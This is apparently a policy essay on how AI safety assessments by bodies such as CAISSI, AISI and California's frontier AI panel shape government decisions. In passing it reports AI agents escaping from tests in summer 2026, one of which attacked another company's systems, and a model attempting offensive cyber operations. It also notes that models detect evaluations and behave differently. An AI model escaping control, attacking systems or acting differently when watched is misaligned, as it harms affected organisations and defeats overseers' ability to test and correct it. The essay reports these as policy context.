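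The halt was partial. In July, CAISSI and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. CAISSI's parent institute published the results on its website. The administration does not seem to allow all bad news about Chinese models, though, since Khanna complains in the letter that CAISSI had also stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in them. In its own AI plan, the administration had told the centre to study that subject and publish "as appropriate".

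Members of both parties objected. Budd, a Republican, wrote to Kratsios and the national cyber director on 30 June to ask that CAISSI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that its earlier work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. In August, Khanna asked the Commerce Department to justify, by 1 September, the changes of director, the block on reports and the reported removal of documents about CAISSI's testing agreements with companies. The White House later did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

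Outsiders know little about how the government now tests models, either. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for the tests but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to hand over key documents. Without the framework, even a published result would be hard to interpret, since readers wouldn't know which tests were used or what counted as passing.

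### Reporting to the White House

CAISSI is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November 2026, two former government officials with knowledge of the discussions told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. ABC News published the account.

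Some people think this could help the centre. An institute with a small budget and an acting director may struggle to get anyone important to read its findings, whereas a White House office can show them to people who can tell several agencies to act. The centre might also get more money.

Critics fear that the White House could politicise decisions on subjects from cybersecurity to biological weapons, and that somebody might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. An official who learns that an American company's best-selling model is unsafe could, for example, ask the testers to take another month and soften the summary instead of demanding an immediate fix.

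Both readings could be right. A White House office that receives every finding first could act quickly on the ones that suit the President and withhold the rest. CAISI would then have more influence but less independence, and its public record would not reliably show what it had found.

The new reporting arrangement may matter less than critics think, because the centre stopped publishing about five months before news of the arrangement. If the Wall Street Journal's sources are right, administration officials could already silence the centre through its existing place in government. Being close to politicians also doesn't by itself stop an institute from publishing. AISI sits inside a department run by a minister, yet it published an embarrassing account of its own testing incident.

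The word "informally" is perhaps the more worrying part. A formal arrangement could specify who sees a draft, who may request changes and whether the original text is kept. Under an informal one, Congress may have no record to request. A larger budget for CAISI and a return to public reporting would support the optimistic reading. A draft and an altered final version, produced by a former tester, would refute it, at least for that report.

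### Whether the tests have changed public policy

A developer that strengthens its safeguards has not changed public policy. The fix covers one company's model and may not carry over to the next version. It doesn't protect against models from a rival that refuses to share them, or against an open-weight model whose users can remove the safeguards. A policy change, such as a shorter repair deadline for water companies, would offer some protection against all of these models.

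The evidence that institutes influence developers is much stronger than the evidence that they influence policy. DSIT's annual report lists the models AISI tested, the staff it hired, the agreements it signed and the trends report it published, all of which are activities or outputs. AISI falls under the department's goal of "technology you can trust". The only key indicator for that goal is the share of adults who say they have recently seen potentially harmful content online, which AISI could do excellent work without affecting.

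Britain has made policy on subjects that AISI studies. In November 2025 the government introduced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require critical suppliers to meet security standards and report incidents promptly. In January 2026 it published a £210 million plan to protect public services from cyberattacks. Emran Mian, the department's top civil servant, linked this work to major attacks on British companies and a growing threat from states and criminals, including "the early signs of AI itself reshaping the threat landscape". AISI may well have identified some of those signs. But Mian named the national cyber security centre, regulators and industry as the department's partners in responding, and the attacks on companies might have been enough on their own to prompt the bill.

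In October 2026 the UK government announced further plans on AI security, including changes to legislation and a new way of responding to incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). AI agents had repeatedly escaped from tests that summer, so ministers had publicly known reasons to act. To credit AISI, we would need a draft or minutes showing that one of its findings changed a particular measure.

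In the United States, the clearest public use of a recent finding is the letter in which Khanna quotes the Kimi K3 assessment and asks how the Commerce Department will prevent similar incidents. This counts as a reference on the Canadian ladder of research use, because Khanna used the finding to question a department with power but the letter did not change a rule.

Some policy effects may be secret. A minister who hears in a classified briefing that a model can help attack a power station might order repairs without telling anyone why. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that the institutes have no effect, but it also means that taxpayers can't check much of the institutes' value.

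In June 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Within days the administration had forced Anthropic to disable its most powerful models. Anthropic said the government cited unspecified national security concerns, so Jassy's warning may not have been the only cause. Still, a company's direct warning to the White House seems to have helped bring quick action, which supports those who think CAISI would achieve more if it were closer to the White House. But the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes the measure as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using the model, which suggests that decisions made this way may be poor ones.

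## What makes decision-makers believe an assessment

Few officials can check a technical finding about an AI model themselves. When Amazon's chief executive told the White House that researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards, officials had to decide how far to trust him and the researchers. Readers of a written assessment face the same problem, and they also have to judge whether it concerns anything they can change and whether its authors listened to more than one side.

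### Credible, relevant and fair

Cash, Clark and colleagues studied scientific advice on water in the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasts, farm research and North Atlantic fisheries in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002). They concluded that advice influences action only if its users find it credible, relevant and fair. Credible advice is scientifically sound. Relevant advice bears on choices the users face and arrives at the right time. Fair advice comes from a process in which the experts considered the views and interests of the people affected. The group repeated the argument in a 2003 journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*.

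These qualities depend on what users think, so the same report can satisfy one audience and fail with another. A state's water officials may trust a survey of an aquifer because good geologists wrote it and other experts reviewed it, but the farmers who pump from the aquifer may think the geologists don't understand local conditions.

Two strong qualities can't make up for a weak one. If readers reject any report that scores below 5 out of 10 on any of the three, a report that scores 9, 9 and 3 fails, while one that scores 6 on all three passes despite its lower average. Cash and colleagues give the example of the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a scientific review that governments, its main audience, largely ignored because its questions held little interest for them. In the early years of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), participants from developing countries questioned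 the fairness of a process that included few of their own scientists.

Nobody has measured where these thresholds lie, so someone can always say that a failed assessment fell short on one of the three. This makes the account more useful as a checklist for planning an assessment than as an explanation of why one failed.

Most readers can't judge the science directly, so they rely on clues such as who took part, how the experts worked and whether the organisation has been right before. These clues conflict for PCAST, whose members include chief executives who know the technology but also sell it. A reader who remembers that they sell it may discount a reassuring chapter and give extra weight to an alarming one, because it seems to go against the members' interests.

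Dunn and Laing (2017), in *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, object that the three qualities reflect what scientists care about. After more than 70 interviews with policymakers in the urban water sector, they proposed applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility instead. Cash and colleagues' definition of relevance already covers applicability and timing, so part of the disagreement is about emphasis. The new list omits fairness, perhaps because policymakers run the process and so seldom feel excluded from it.

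### What a sponsor's involvement costs

Raising one of the three qualities can lower another. A sponsor who helps choose the questions is more likely to get relevant answers, but outsiders may suspect that politics shaped the findings. Keeping the experts away from officials protects the experts' credibility, though they may spend a year on questions nobody in government is asking. Inviting more groups makes the process fairer but can shift the assessment away from the decision the sponsor has to make.

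CAISSI's informal reporting to a White House office, for example, probably helps the centre's staff learn what senior officials want to know. But if the centre now announced that a leading American model was safe, sceptics would have a new reason to doubt the finding, even if nobody had altered it.

Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues (2014), in *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy*, identified four similar trade-offs in work on biodiversity, including one between speed and quality. PCAST also faces that trade-off because of the 120-day deadline.

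An assessment can be made more relevant without becoming less credible. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and state officials chose the questions for a computer model of their aquifer, such as what would happen if the state capped pumping or if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Federal scientists built the model and had other experts review it, and local technicians supplied measurements from wells. A district manager and a county adviser, both accountable to several of the groups, kept these roles separate. Because the farmers influenced the questions but not the calculations, their involvement made the results more relevant without making them look biased. Several Texas districts without such an arrangement wanted to limit pumping in the late 1990s but had no model that would convince their voters. The districts may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

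Another way to keep the roles separate is to involve the sponsor only at certain times. The US National Assessment of Climate Change began with regional groups that discussed what it should cover, and experts did most of the later analysis. A sponsor of an AI assessment could likewise agree on the questions in public and then stay out until the report was finished. But then nobody could easily redirect the work if, say, an AI agent escaped from a test halfway through the assessment.

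### Advocates and honest brokers

Readers' trust in experts also depends on how the experts treat the available choices. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles an expert can take. Suppose a minister has just learned that an AI model helps amateurs break into water systems.

- A *pure scientist* publishes the test results and takes no interest in what the minister does with them.
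- A *science arbiter* answers the minister's factual questions, for example by explaining that four attempts in ten succeeded.
- An *issue advocate* argues for one response, such as licensing the model, and presents the evidence that supports it.
- An *honest broker* sets out several responses, from licensing to faster software repairs to doing nothing, and explains what each would cost and achieve.

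Pielke thinks an arbiter is enough when people share a goal and the facts are fairly settled. When values conflict and the facts are uncertain, as with most proposals to regulate AI, factual answers won't settle the matter, and an expert who wants to be involved has to choose between advocacy and brokering. He accepts open advocacy but objects to experts who argue for a policy while claiming only to report the science, because readers who notice will stop trusting the science as well.

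The Office of Technology Assessment came close to the broker's role by listing options neutrally. Brokering suits a mixed panel better than a single author, because one expert rarely knows enough about every option. It also takes longer than advocacy, so it is a poor fit for emergencies. If testers find that a model due for release tomorrow gives reliable instructions for making a dangerous virus, they should tell the minister to stop the release rather than take time to prepare a balanced list of alternatives.

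### Evidence in comments on US AI rules

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues applied Pielke's roles to the comments that companies, universities and others send to US agencies. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI issued by 10 federal agencies. They kept 2,664 after dropping comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, and near-identical letters from organised campaigns. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. When they checked its output against comments they had labelled by hand, about four in five of the citations it extracted were correct.

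The table compares each group with businesses, for comments of the same length.

| Who commented | Sources cited, relative to businesses | Research articles cited, relative to businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |

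A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, mostly websites, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at 3.3 times the businesses' rate. About 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and no group's share of preprints differed reliably from the others'.

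Tran and colleagues found little sign in the comments that companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, though they had reason to expect it. They call the civil society groups "honest brokers" because these groups drew on every kind of source. Businesses relied more on their own status and experience, so the paper calls them "issue advocates". Universities and government bodies came closer to "science arbiters", since each mostly cited the kind of material that institutions like it produce.

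The data don't fully support these labels. An honest broker widens the choice of policies, but the researchers counted sources and did not record which policies a comment favoured. A campaign group that cites 40 reports, all in favour of a ban, is an advocate, but counting its sources could make it look like an honest broker. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only a comment's capacity to widen or narrow the evidence.

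The results on self-citation may be more useful to a regulator. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own organisation's work, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations. These were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions. An official who wants to know whether a comment reflects more than one organisation's view would therefore do better to check who wrote its sources than what kind of organisation sent it.

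The study can't show whether regulators believed comments with more citations. In an earlier survey, former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But Tran and colleagues also cite research on congressional committees and think tanks, where only 5% of the scientific papers cited by either political side were cited by both. If readers on each side trust different research, citing more of it may not persuade people who doubt a finding.

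### The International AI Safety Report

The second International AI Safety Report is the most ambitious attempt so far to write an AI assessment that many governments will accept. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for the series. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) led the team of more than 30 people who wrote this edition, and staff from AISI and the Canadian institute Mila provided the secretariat.

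The writers tried to make the assessment credible and fair through its review process. Outside specialists read early drafts. Then a panel with one nominee each from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN commented on the full text, as did senior researchers, civil society groups and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers were free to decide how to use it.

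The IPCC gives governments more power, because they approve the summary of each of its reports line by line. This lets a government weaken a sentence it dislikes, but also makes it harder for that government to disown the text. The AI report's writers kept control of their wording, so no government is committed to it. The United States, which has more influence over leading AI companies than any other government, backed the 2025 edition but declined to back the new one after commenting on drafts. It gave no public reason, so we can't tell whether it objected to the contents or to international reports in general.

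Leaving out policy recommendations probably helped governments as different as China's and Britain's take part, and it protects the writers from being accused of choosing evidence to suit a policy. But an official who finishes the chapter on cyberattacks still has to work out what to do.

The choice of subjects involved a similar trade-off. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. This one concentrates on risks from the most capable models, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's scientific panel. A narrower report can go deeper, but readers who care most about the omitted subjects may find it less fair. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that for his country AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and calls for fair access to computing power and data.

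Bengio and colleagues say openly that the evidence is uneven. They consider it robust for damage from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity weaknesses, but for dangers that depend on future models they have to rely on theory, modelling and laboratory studies. On biological weapons, they report that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that their models would help novices, which is different from showing that the models would. They list the gaps in the evidence for each risk and describe four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, from stagnation to acceleration, instead of choosing one forecast.

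The February 2026 assessment used evidence published before December 2025, which had become a problem by the summer. It stated that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control in a way that left people no clear means of regaining it. The breakouts of summer 2026 did not disprove this, because people did regain control, but an official reading it in September would have wanted to know whether the writers still believed it.

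Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, calls the report series the best available synthesis but argues that a synthesis differs from a consensus. A synthesis gathers what researchers have found, including any existing agreement, while forming a consensus requires researchers to meet, argue and work out what they can jointly support. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to organise this. The conference could attract the right people, but it depends heavily on funding from AI companies. Bommasani thinks the organisers could manage this conflict of interest.

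### How much evidence should come before action

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may already have been hurt.

Bommasani puts more weight on evidence, arguing that policymakers should favour measures that are technically feasible and backed by research, and that agreement among scientists would help identify them. Bommasani concedes that evidence and consensus often emerge slowly, and that governments have made important policy without consulting scientists at all. Bommasani proposes producing both much faster, so that governments don't have to act without them.

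In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued against requiring a high standard of proof before regulating AI. They point out that such a standard favours risks that are easy to measure, and that AI companies control much of the information researchers would need to meet it. Tobacco and oil companies delayed regulation for years by asking for more research. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell therefore want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements that companies document and report what their systems do. These rules are less burdensome than a ban if the danger proves small, and they shorten the wait for evidence if it is large.

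Tran and colleagues suspect that some companies are already using the tactic, because businesses cited so little evidence in their comments while calling for "evidence-based policymaking". This is weak evidence of motive, since a company may cite few sources because it is describing its own product or because its lawyers had little time.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Both want more evidence, and Bommasani and Casper both belonged to the group that wrote the 2026 report. The sides differ over what governments should do in the meantime. People also disagree about what counts as evidence, which a 2025 report for California's governor defined broadly.

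No single standard of proof suits every decision. Suppose a study will establish in one year whether a danger is real. If it is, it will cause £2 billion of damage during that year, all of which the government could prevent by adopting a rule now that costs £100 million a year. If the probability that the danger is real is *p*, waiting costs *p* × £2 billion on average, and acting costs £100 million. The government should therefore adopt the rule if *p* is above 5%, even if the danger is probably not real.

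That assumes the government can repeal the rule as soon as the study finds no danger. If an unnecessary rule would instead last five years, imposing it costs £500 million, while acting against a real danger still saves £1.9 billion, so the break-even probability rises to about 21%. A person who wants more evidence before acting may therefore agree about the size of the danger but expect unnecessary rules to last longer.

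To use this reasoning, a minister needs to know how likely the danger is and how bad it would be. British ministers once received a report that contained a version of both, but for years they repeated only one.

### What ministers heard about mad cow disease

In 1986 British government vets identified BSE, or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle. Two years later the government asked four scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood, to advise on what it meant for animals and people. None of them specialised in such diseases. In their report of February 1989, they judged it "most unlikely that BSE will have any implications for human health", but added that if they were wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious".

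The group had little direct evidence about how BSE affected people, so they reasoned largely from scrapie, a similar disease that British sheep had carried for about 200 years without apparent harm to the people who ate them. This was a sensible place to start, but nobody knew whether BSE would behave the same way.

Ministers and officials mostly repeated the reassuring half of the judgement. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, most likely from exposure to BSE. The new form has since killed 178 people in Britain.

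A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips, a senior judge, concluded in October 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers had believed the risk was remote and had wanted to prevent a panic. But the inquiry also found that people had cited the Southwood report for years as if it had scientifically established that the risk was remote, when it had offered only a provisional opinion.

This mistake affected the precautions too. Southwood's group advised manufacturers to keep certain cattle organs out of baby food. In 1996 Southwood said that the group had considered asking for a wider ban but thought the agriculture ministry would never accept it. In November 1989 the government went further than the advice and banned those organs from all human food. According to the Phillips inquiry, however, it played down the ban's importance for public health. Slaughterhouse workers who had heard that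 beef was perfectly safe had little reason to be careful, and in 1995 inspectors found that some slaughterhouses were leaving pieces of spinal cord in carcasses.

Clearer wording might not have saved many of the victims, some of whom probably caught the disease before the report came out. But the case complicates the advice to make an assessment credible, relevant and fair. Ministers found the Southwood report credible and relevant, but the version they believed was simpler and more confident than the one the scientists wrote.

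### Stating probability, severity and disagreement

"Most unlikely" might mean one chance in 20 to one reader and one in 10,000 to another. If the phrase describes a disease outbreak that would kill 100,000 people, the expected death toll is 5,000 on the first reading and 10 on the second. An assessor can avoid this ambiguity by giving a number or a range, or by defining the words. The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for a probability of at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" for at most 1%.

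Probability and severity belong in the same sentence. Southwood's group put them in separate sentences, which made it easy to quote one without the other. To use invented figures, the group could have written that the disease had a 2% chance of spreading to people and would kill between 1,000 and 100,000 of them if it did. A minister could still quote only the 2%, but a journalist with the report would quickly notice the omission.

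Readers also need to know what an estimate is based on. A 2% chance based on thousands of observations is much firmer than a 2% chance based on a comparison with sheep, and a single new case could overturn the second estimate. Test results on AI models need the same care. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so a test in which a model does nothing dangerous deserves less confidence than one in which it does. Assessors should say what new evidence would change an estimate and when someone will review it.

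Disagreement among the experts is harder to report well. Suppose nine of ten experts put the chance of a disaster at 1% and the tenth puts it at 40%. The median is 1% and the average is 4.9%. In the earlier example, where acting is worthwhile above 5%, the minister would wait if given only these figures, and wouldn't know that one expert put the risk at eight times that threshold. That expert may have made a mistake or may know something the others don't. The report should therefore give the full spread of estimates and the dissenter's reasons. According to Bommasani, IPCC authors try to reach agreement through discussion instead of voting, and where they fail, they can describe the competing interpretations and record dissent.

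Cash and colleagues warn that opponents of an assessment will use its stated uncertainties to attack it, and a company that dislikes a finding will quote any expert who dissented. Numbers can also make a guess look like a measurement, especially for a disaster that has never happened. Giving a wide range and explaining where it came from reduces that danger. A minister may find "between 0.1% and 10%" too vague to be useful, but it is more informative than "unlikely". If a rule is worth adopting at any probability above 0.05%, the whole range is above the threshold and the minister can act without waiting for the experts to agree. If the threshold is 5%, it falls inside the range, and the minister knows that a better estimate is worth paying for.

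## When an assessment leads directly to a decision

A minister can believe an assessment, know how likely and severe the danger is, and still be unable to act on it. Instrumental use, in which a finding changes a particular decision, seems to depend on four further conditions, most of which the assessor doesn't control.

### Four conditions for instrumental use

In the hypothetical water case, the head of the regulator had the legal power to set the deadline for software repairs and was already about to set one. The assessment's answer was 14 days, a number staff could write into the rule that afternoon. The water companies would have preferred 90 days, but the regulator could tolerate their complaints.

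An assessment therefore seems to lead directly to a decision only when the person responsible has the authority to act, a decision is already due, a proposal is ready to adopt, and that person can tolerate the political consequences. If one of these conditions is missing, the same finding may change nothing. Perhaps only parliament can set the repair deadline, or the regulator set it last year and won't review it until 2030. The assessor may have advised only "stronger security", leaving somebody else to work out what to require. Or faster repairs may add £30 to every household's water bill just before an election.

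If each condition had a 50% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold for one in 16 assessments. When a sponsor asks for advice on a decision it is about to make, the first two already hold, so the chance rises to one in four. In practice the conditions are not independent. A disaster, for example, can force an official to face a decision and also quieten opposition to it.

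### Policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments suddenly act on a problem they have ignored for years. He interviewed people who worked on US health and transport policy in the late 1970s, and described three "streams" that mostly run separately. The first is the problems that officials have come to think they should fix. The second is proposals, which specialists often develop for years before anyone in power wants them. The third is politics, including elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests.

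A policy window is a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, making change possible. Kingdon thought that policy entrepreneurs, his term for people who invest time and reputation in an idea, often connect the three before the window closes.

Some opportunities to change policy are predictable. A legislature passes a budget every year, and a law with an expiry date needs renewal. An assessor can plan for these by working back from the date. Other opportunities arise without warning, after a plane crash or a surprise election result. A study that begins only then may finish after people have lost interest, so the proposal has to exist beforehand.

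Policy windows are much easier to spot after a reform has passed than before. If every period of reform counts as a window, Kingdon's account can never be proved wrong, so a fairer test is to name the window in advance. For instance, the AI breakouts of summer 2026 probably opened one in Washington, and observers can check whether it is still open when PCAST reports.

### What 51 national security commissions achieved

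In *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, Tama (2011) studied all 51 commissions that reported on US national security between 1981 and 2006. He counted only temporary panels that included at least one private citizen and had no power except to advise.

Tama measured a commission's impact by checking whether the government adopted its main recommendations, wholly or partly, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff and officials, and asked them to rate a commission's impact on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large). *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of Tama's book with his reply, gives a median score of 2.95. The commission on the 11 September attacks scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

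The statistical tests in Tama's book, *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, supported the predictions that commissions would have more influence if they followed a crisis, if the executive branch rather than Congress set them up, and if they had a fairly narrow mandate. Tama later explained in an article for Good Authority that after a disaster, politicians are under pressure to change something but often don't know or agree on what. A commission can give them a single plan to argue about. Executive commissions start sooner and their members tend to be less divided. A narrow mandate lets a commission finish quickly and leaves it with fewer groups to please.

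Unanimity seems to help, but it can't explain much of the difference between commissions because most of them achieve it. *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama, 2011) reports that more than two-thirds of the commissions Tama studied issued unanimous reports. He considers unanimity a powerful signal, but not enough without a crisis. His example of a divided panel is President Obama's 2010 commission on the national debt, whose final proposals only 11 of 18 members supported. Twelve members were serving in Congress, where they faced the usual party pressures. But there was also no sense of crisis, and the proposals would have raised taxes and cut spending for millions of people, so their failure doesn't show how much the dissent mattered.

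The 11 September commission does not fit two of the three rules, since Congress created it and its mandate was broad. Its members made up for this by campaigning for their proposals long after the report came out. Harold Brown, who led a commission on the intelligence agencies in 1995–96, told Tama that his panel had not campaigned like this.

A commission can also influence a decision its members never expected. In January 2001 a panel led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned of a direct attack on American soil and proposed a homeland security agency. President Bush and Vice President Cheney declined a briefing, and in August 2001 the report would have looked like a clear case of non-use. After the September 11 attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman took up the proposal, and in November 2002 it became the Department of Homeland Security, with some 180,000 employees. A congressional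 aide told Tama that the department would not exist without the commission.

Tama's impact scores deserve some caution. Each rests on two to 20 interviews, with a median of six. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers, had worked for Brown's commission. He objected that it scored only 2.78, while a later commission on terrorism scored 3.08 even though the government adopted none of its main recommendations over the next 18 months. Johnson had a stake in the comparison, but he identified a real mismatch between score and adoption.

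Tama also counted a recommendation as adopted even if officials later carried it out badly. For example, Congress created a director of national intelligence but gave the director less power than the 11 September commission wanted. The political scientist Amy Zegart counted only recommendations that were carried out, and found that intelligence commissions in the 1990s achieved very little. Tama replied that this was partly because there was no major crisis in those years.

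The larger problem is that a crisis makes reform more likely with or without a commission. Suppose that in quiet times a reform has a 10% chance of passing, which a commission raises to 15%. After an attack, the chance is 60% without a commission and 75% with one. Judged by how often reforms pass, commissions that follow a crisis look five times as effective as those in quiet times (75% against 15%), but their true effect is only three times as large (15 percentage points against 5). Tama may well be right that crises make commissions more effective and still overstate by how much.

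PCAST's report will have two of the three advantages, since a White House task force asked for it and it follows a series of alarming incidents, but its mandate is broad. Tama also points out that security reforms seldom affect most Americans' standard of living, which limits opposition. Rules for AI companies would be costly for some of the richest firms in the country, so comparing PCAST's report to those of terrorism commissions may be too optimistic.

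### California's path from a veto to a law

California passed its AI safety law without waiting for a disaster. In 2024 the state legislature approved SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the largest AI models. The bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, be able to shut it down, and submit to outside audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025). It would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee developers.

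Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove equally dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. But he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe and that "safety protocols must be adopted". He wanted an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems first.

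In the veto message, Newsom thus committed to acting later and identified what was missing. He asked three people to lead a study: the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and Fortune (2024) noted that her AI start-up had raised $230 million. Technology companies were unlikely to see a panel she helped lead as hostile.

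The panel published a draft on 18 March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. Universities, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them. Some respondents complained that the draft compared AI companies with tobacco and oil companies, which had been far less open about their products. Others wanted an exact definition of a reportable incident, or doubted that the state had the expertise to regulate AI.

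The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out on 17 June. It added newer evidence of danger, including Anthropic's decision to put extra safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because the company could not rule out that they were needed. It also strengthened the criticism of rules based only on the computing power used to train a model. It did not argue for or against any bill.

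Wiener was already preparing a bill, SB 53. When he introduced it early in 2025, he said he was "closely monitoring" the panel's work, according to Tech Policy Press. The state senate passed the bill by 37 votes to none on 28 May, three weeks before the panel's final report. On 9 July Wiener announced amendments that greatly expanded the bill. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored it, said the amendments would codify the panel's recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

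All four conditions eventually held. Newsom could sign or veto, and no rule obliged him to follow the panel, but he had promised to do something. The legislative calendar set a deadline, and the report arrived about three months before the session ended, which left time to rewrite the bill. Wiener had a bill that could include the recommendations. The political downside took longest to resolve.

### How the law compares with the report

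The same committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), describes the bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations. The bill follows them closely on incident reporting and much more loosely elsewhere.

| Subject | The report's advice | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Have developers disclose data sources, safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects after release | Large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments for each new model. They need not disclose data sources or how people use the model |
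| Outside testing | Expand independent evaluation and protect researchers who test models | Large developers state how far outsiders took part. There is no compulsory audit and no protection for outside researchers |
| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting people who report dangers that break no law, and weigh the costs of including contractors | Protects employees who work on serious safety risks, even if the danger they report breaks no law. Contractors are excluded |
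| Incident reporting | Require reports from developers, let users report voluntarily, and begin with a narrow list of harms | Developers report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The public may also report |
| Thresholds | Match the threshold to the aim, avoid relying on computing power alone, and make it easy to change | Covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The strictest duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |

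Newsom had signed a separate law on training data in 2024, which partly explains why SB 53 leaves data out.

Bommasani and colleagues advised against general thresholds based on a company's size, because small firms, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models. SB 53 nevertheless uses revenue to decide which companies have the strictest duties. This spares start-ups, which made the bill easier to pass, but a small company with a very dangerous model would have lighter duties.

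The thresholds are also hard to reconcile with the veto. Newsom rejected SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest models, yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, also focuses on them. The burden on companies changed far more. SB 1047 would have prohibited some releases, while SB 53 mostly requires developers to explain what they are doing. This suggests that the political consequences of signing the earlier bill mattered at least as much as any lack of evidence.

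The incident rules show how a law can follow a recommendation and still miss important events. The report advised starting with a tightly defined set of harms so that officials would not be overwhelmed by trivial reports. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The OpenAI agent that escaped in summer 2026 and attacked another company's systems would probably not have met that test, since nobody is known to have been hurt, though it might have qualified under a separate rule for models that deceive their developers. Aviation regulators, by contrast, collect reports of near misses so that they can learn about dangers before anyone is hurt.

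### What the governor's request left out

The report does not cover AI's effects on jobs, the environmental impact of data centres or the full range of ways to misuse AI. Bommasani and colleagues say they concentrated on the most capable models, "consistent with the Working Group's understanding of Governor Newsom's request". They also treated several subjects from the public comments as outside their scope, including particular uses of AI, education and training, public funding for research, the regulation of open models, and whether California had enough expertise to enforce new rules.

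This is unusually clear evidence that a sponsor's request can limit which risks an assessment covers. But the word "understanding" matters, because a panel could easily have read the request, as the report describes it, to include jobs. Newsom asked for help with the "deployment, use, and governance of generative AI", including guardrails against material risks. Either the request was narrower in conversation than on paper, or the writers narrowed it themselves, perhaps because they knew which bill the governor had just vetoed.

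Covering only one kind of model probably made the report more useful to Wiener, because its eight principles fitted into one bill. A chapter on data centres would have concerned other committees and industries. But if AI's effect on jobs turns out to be the larger problem for Californians, the law the panel helped get passed will not have addressed it.

### Whether the report made the difference

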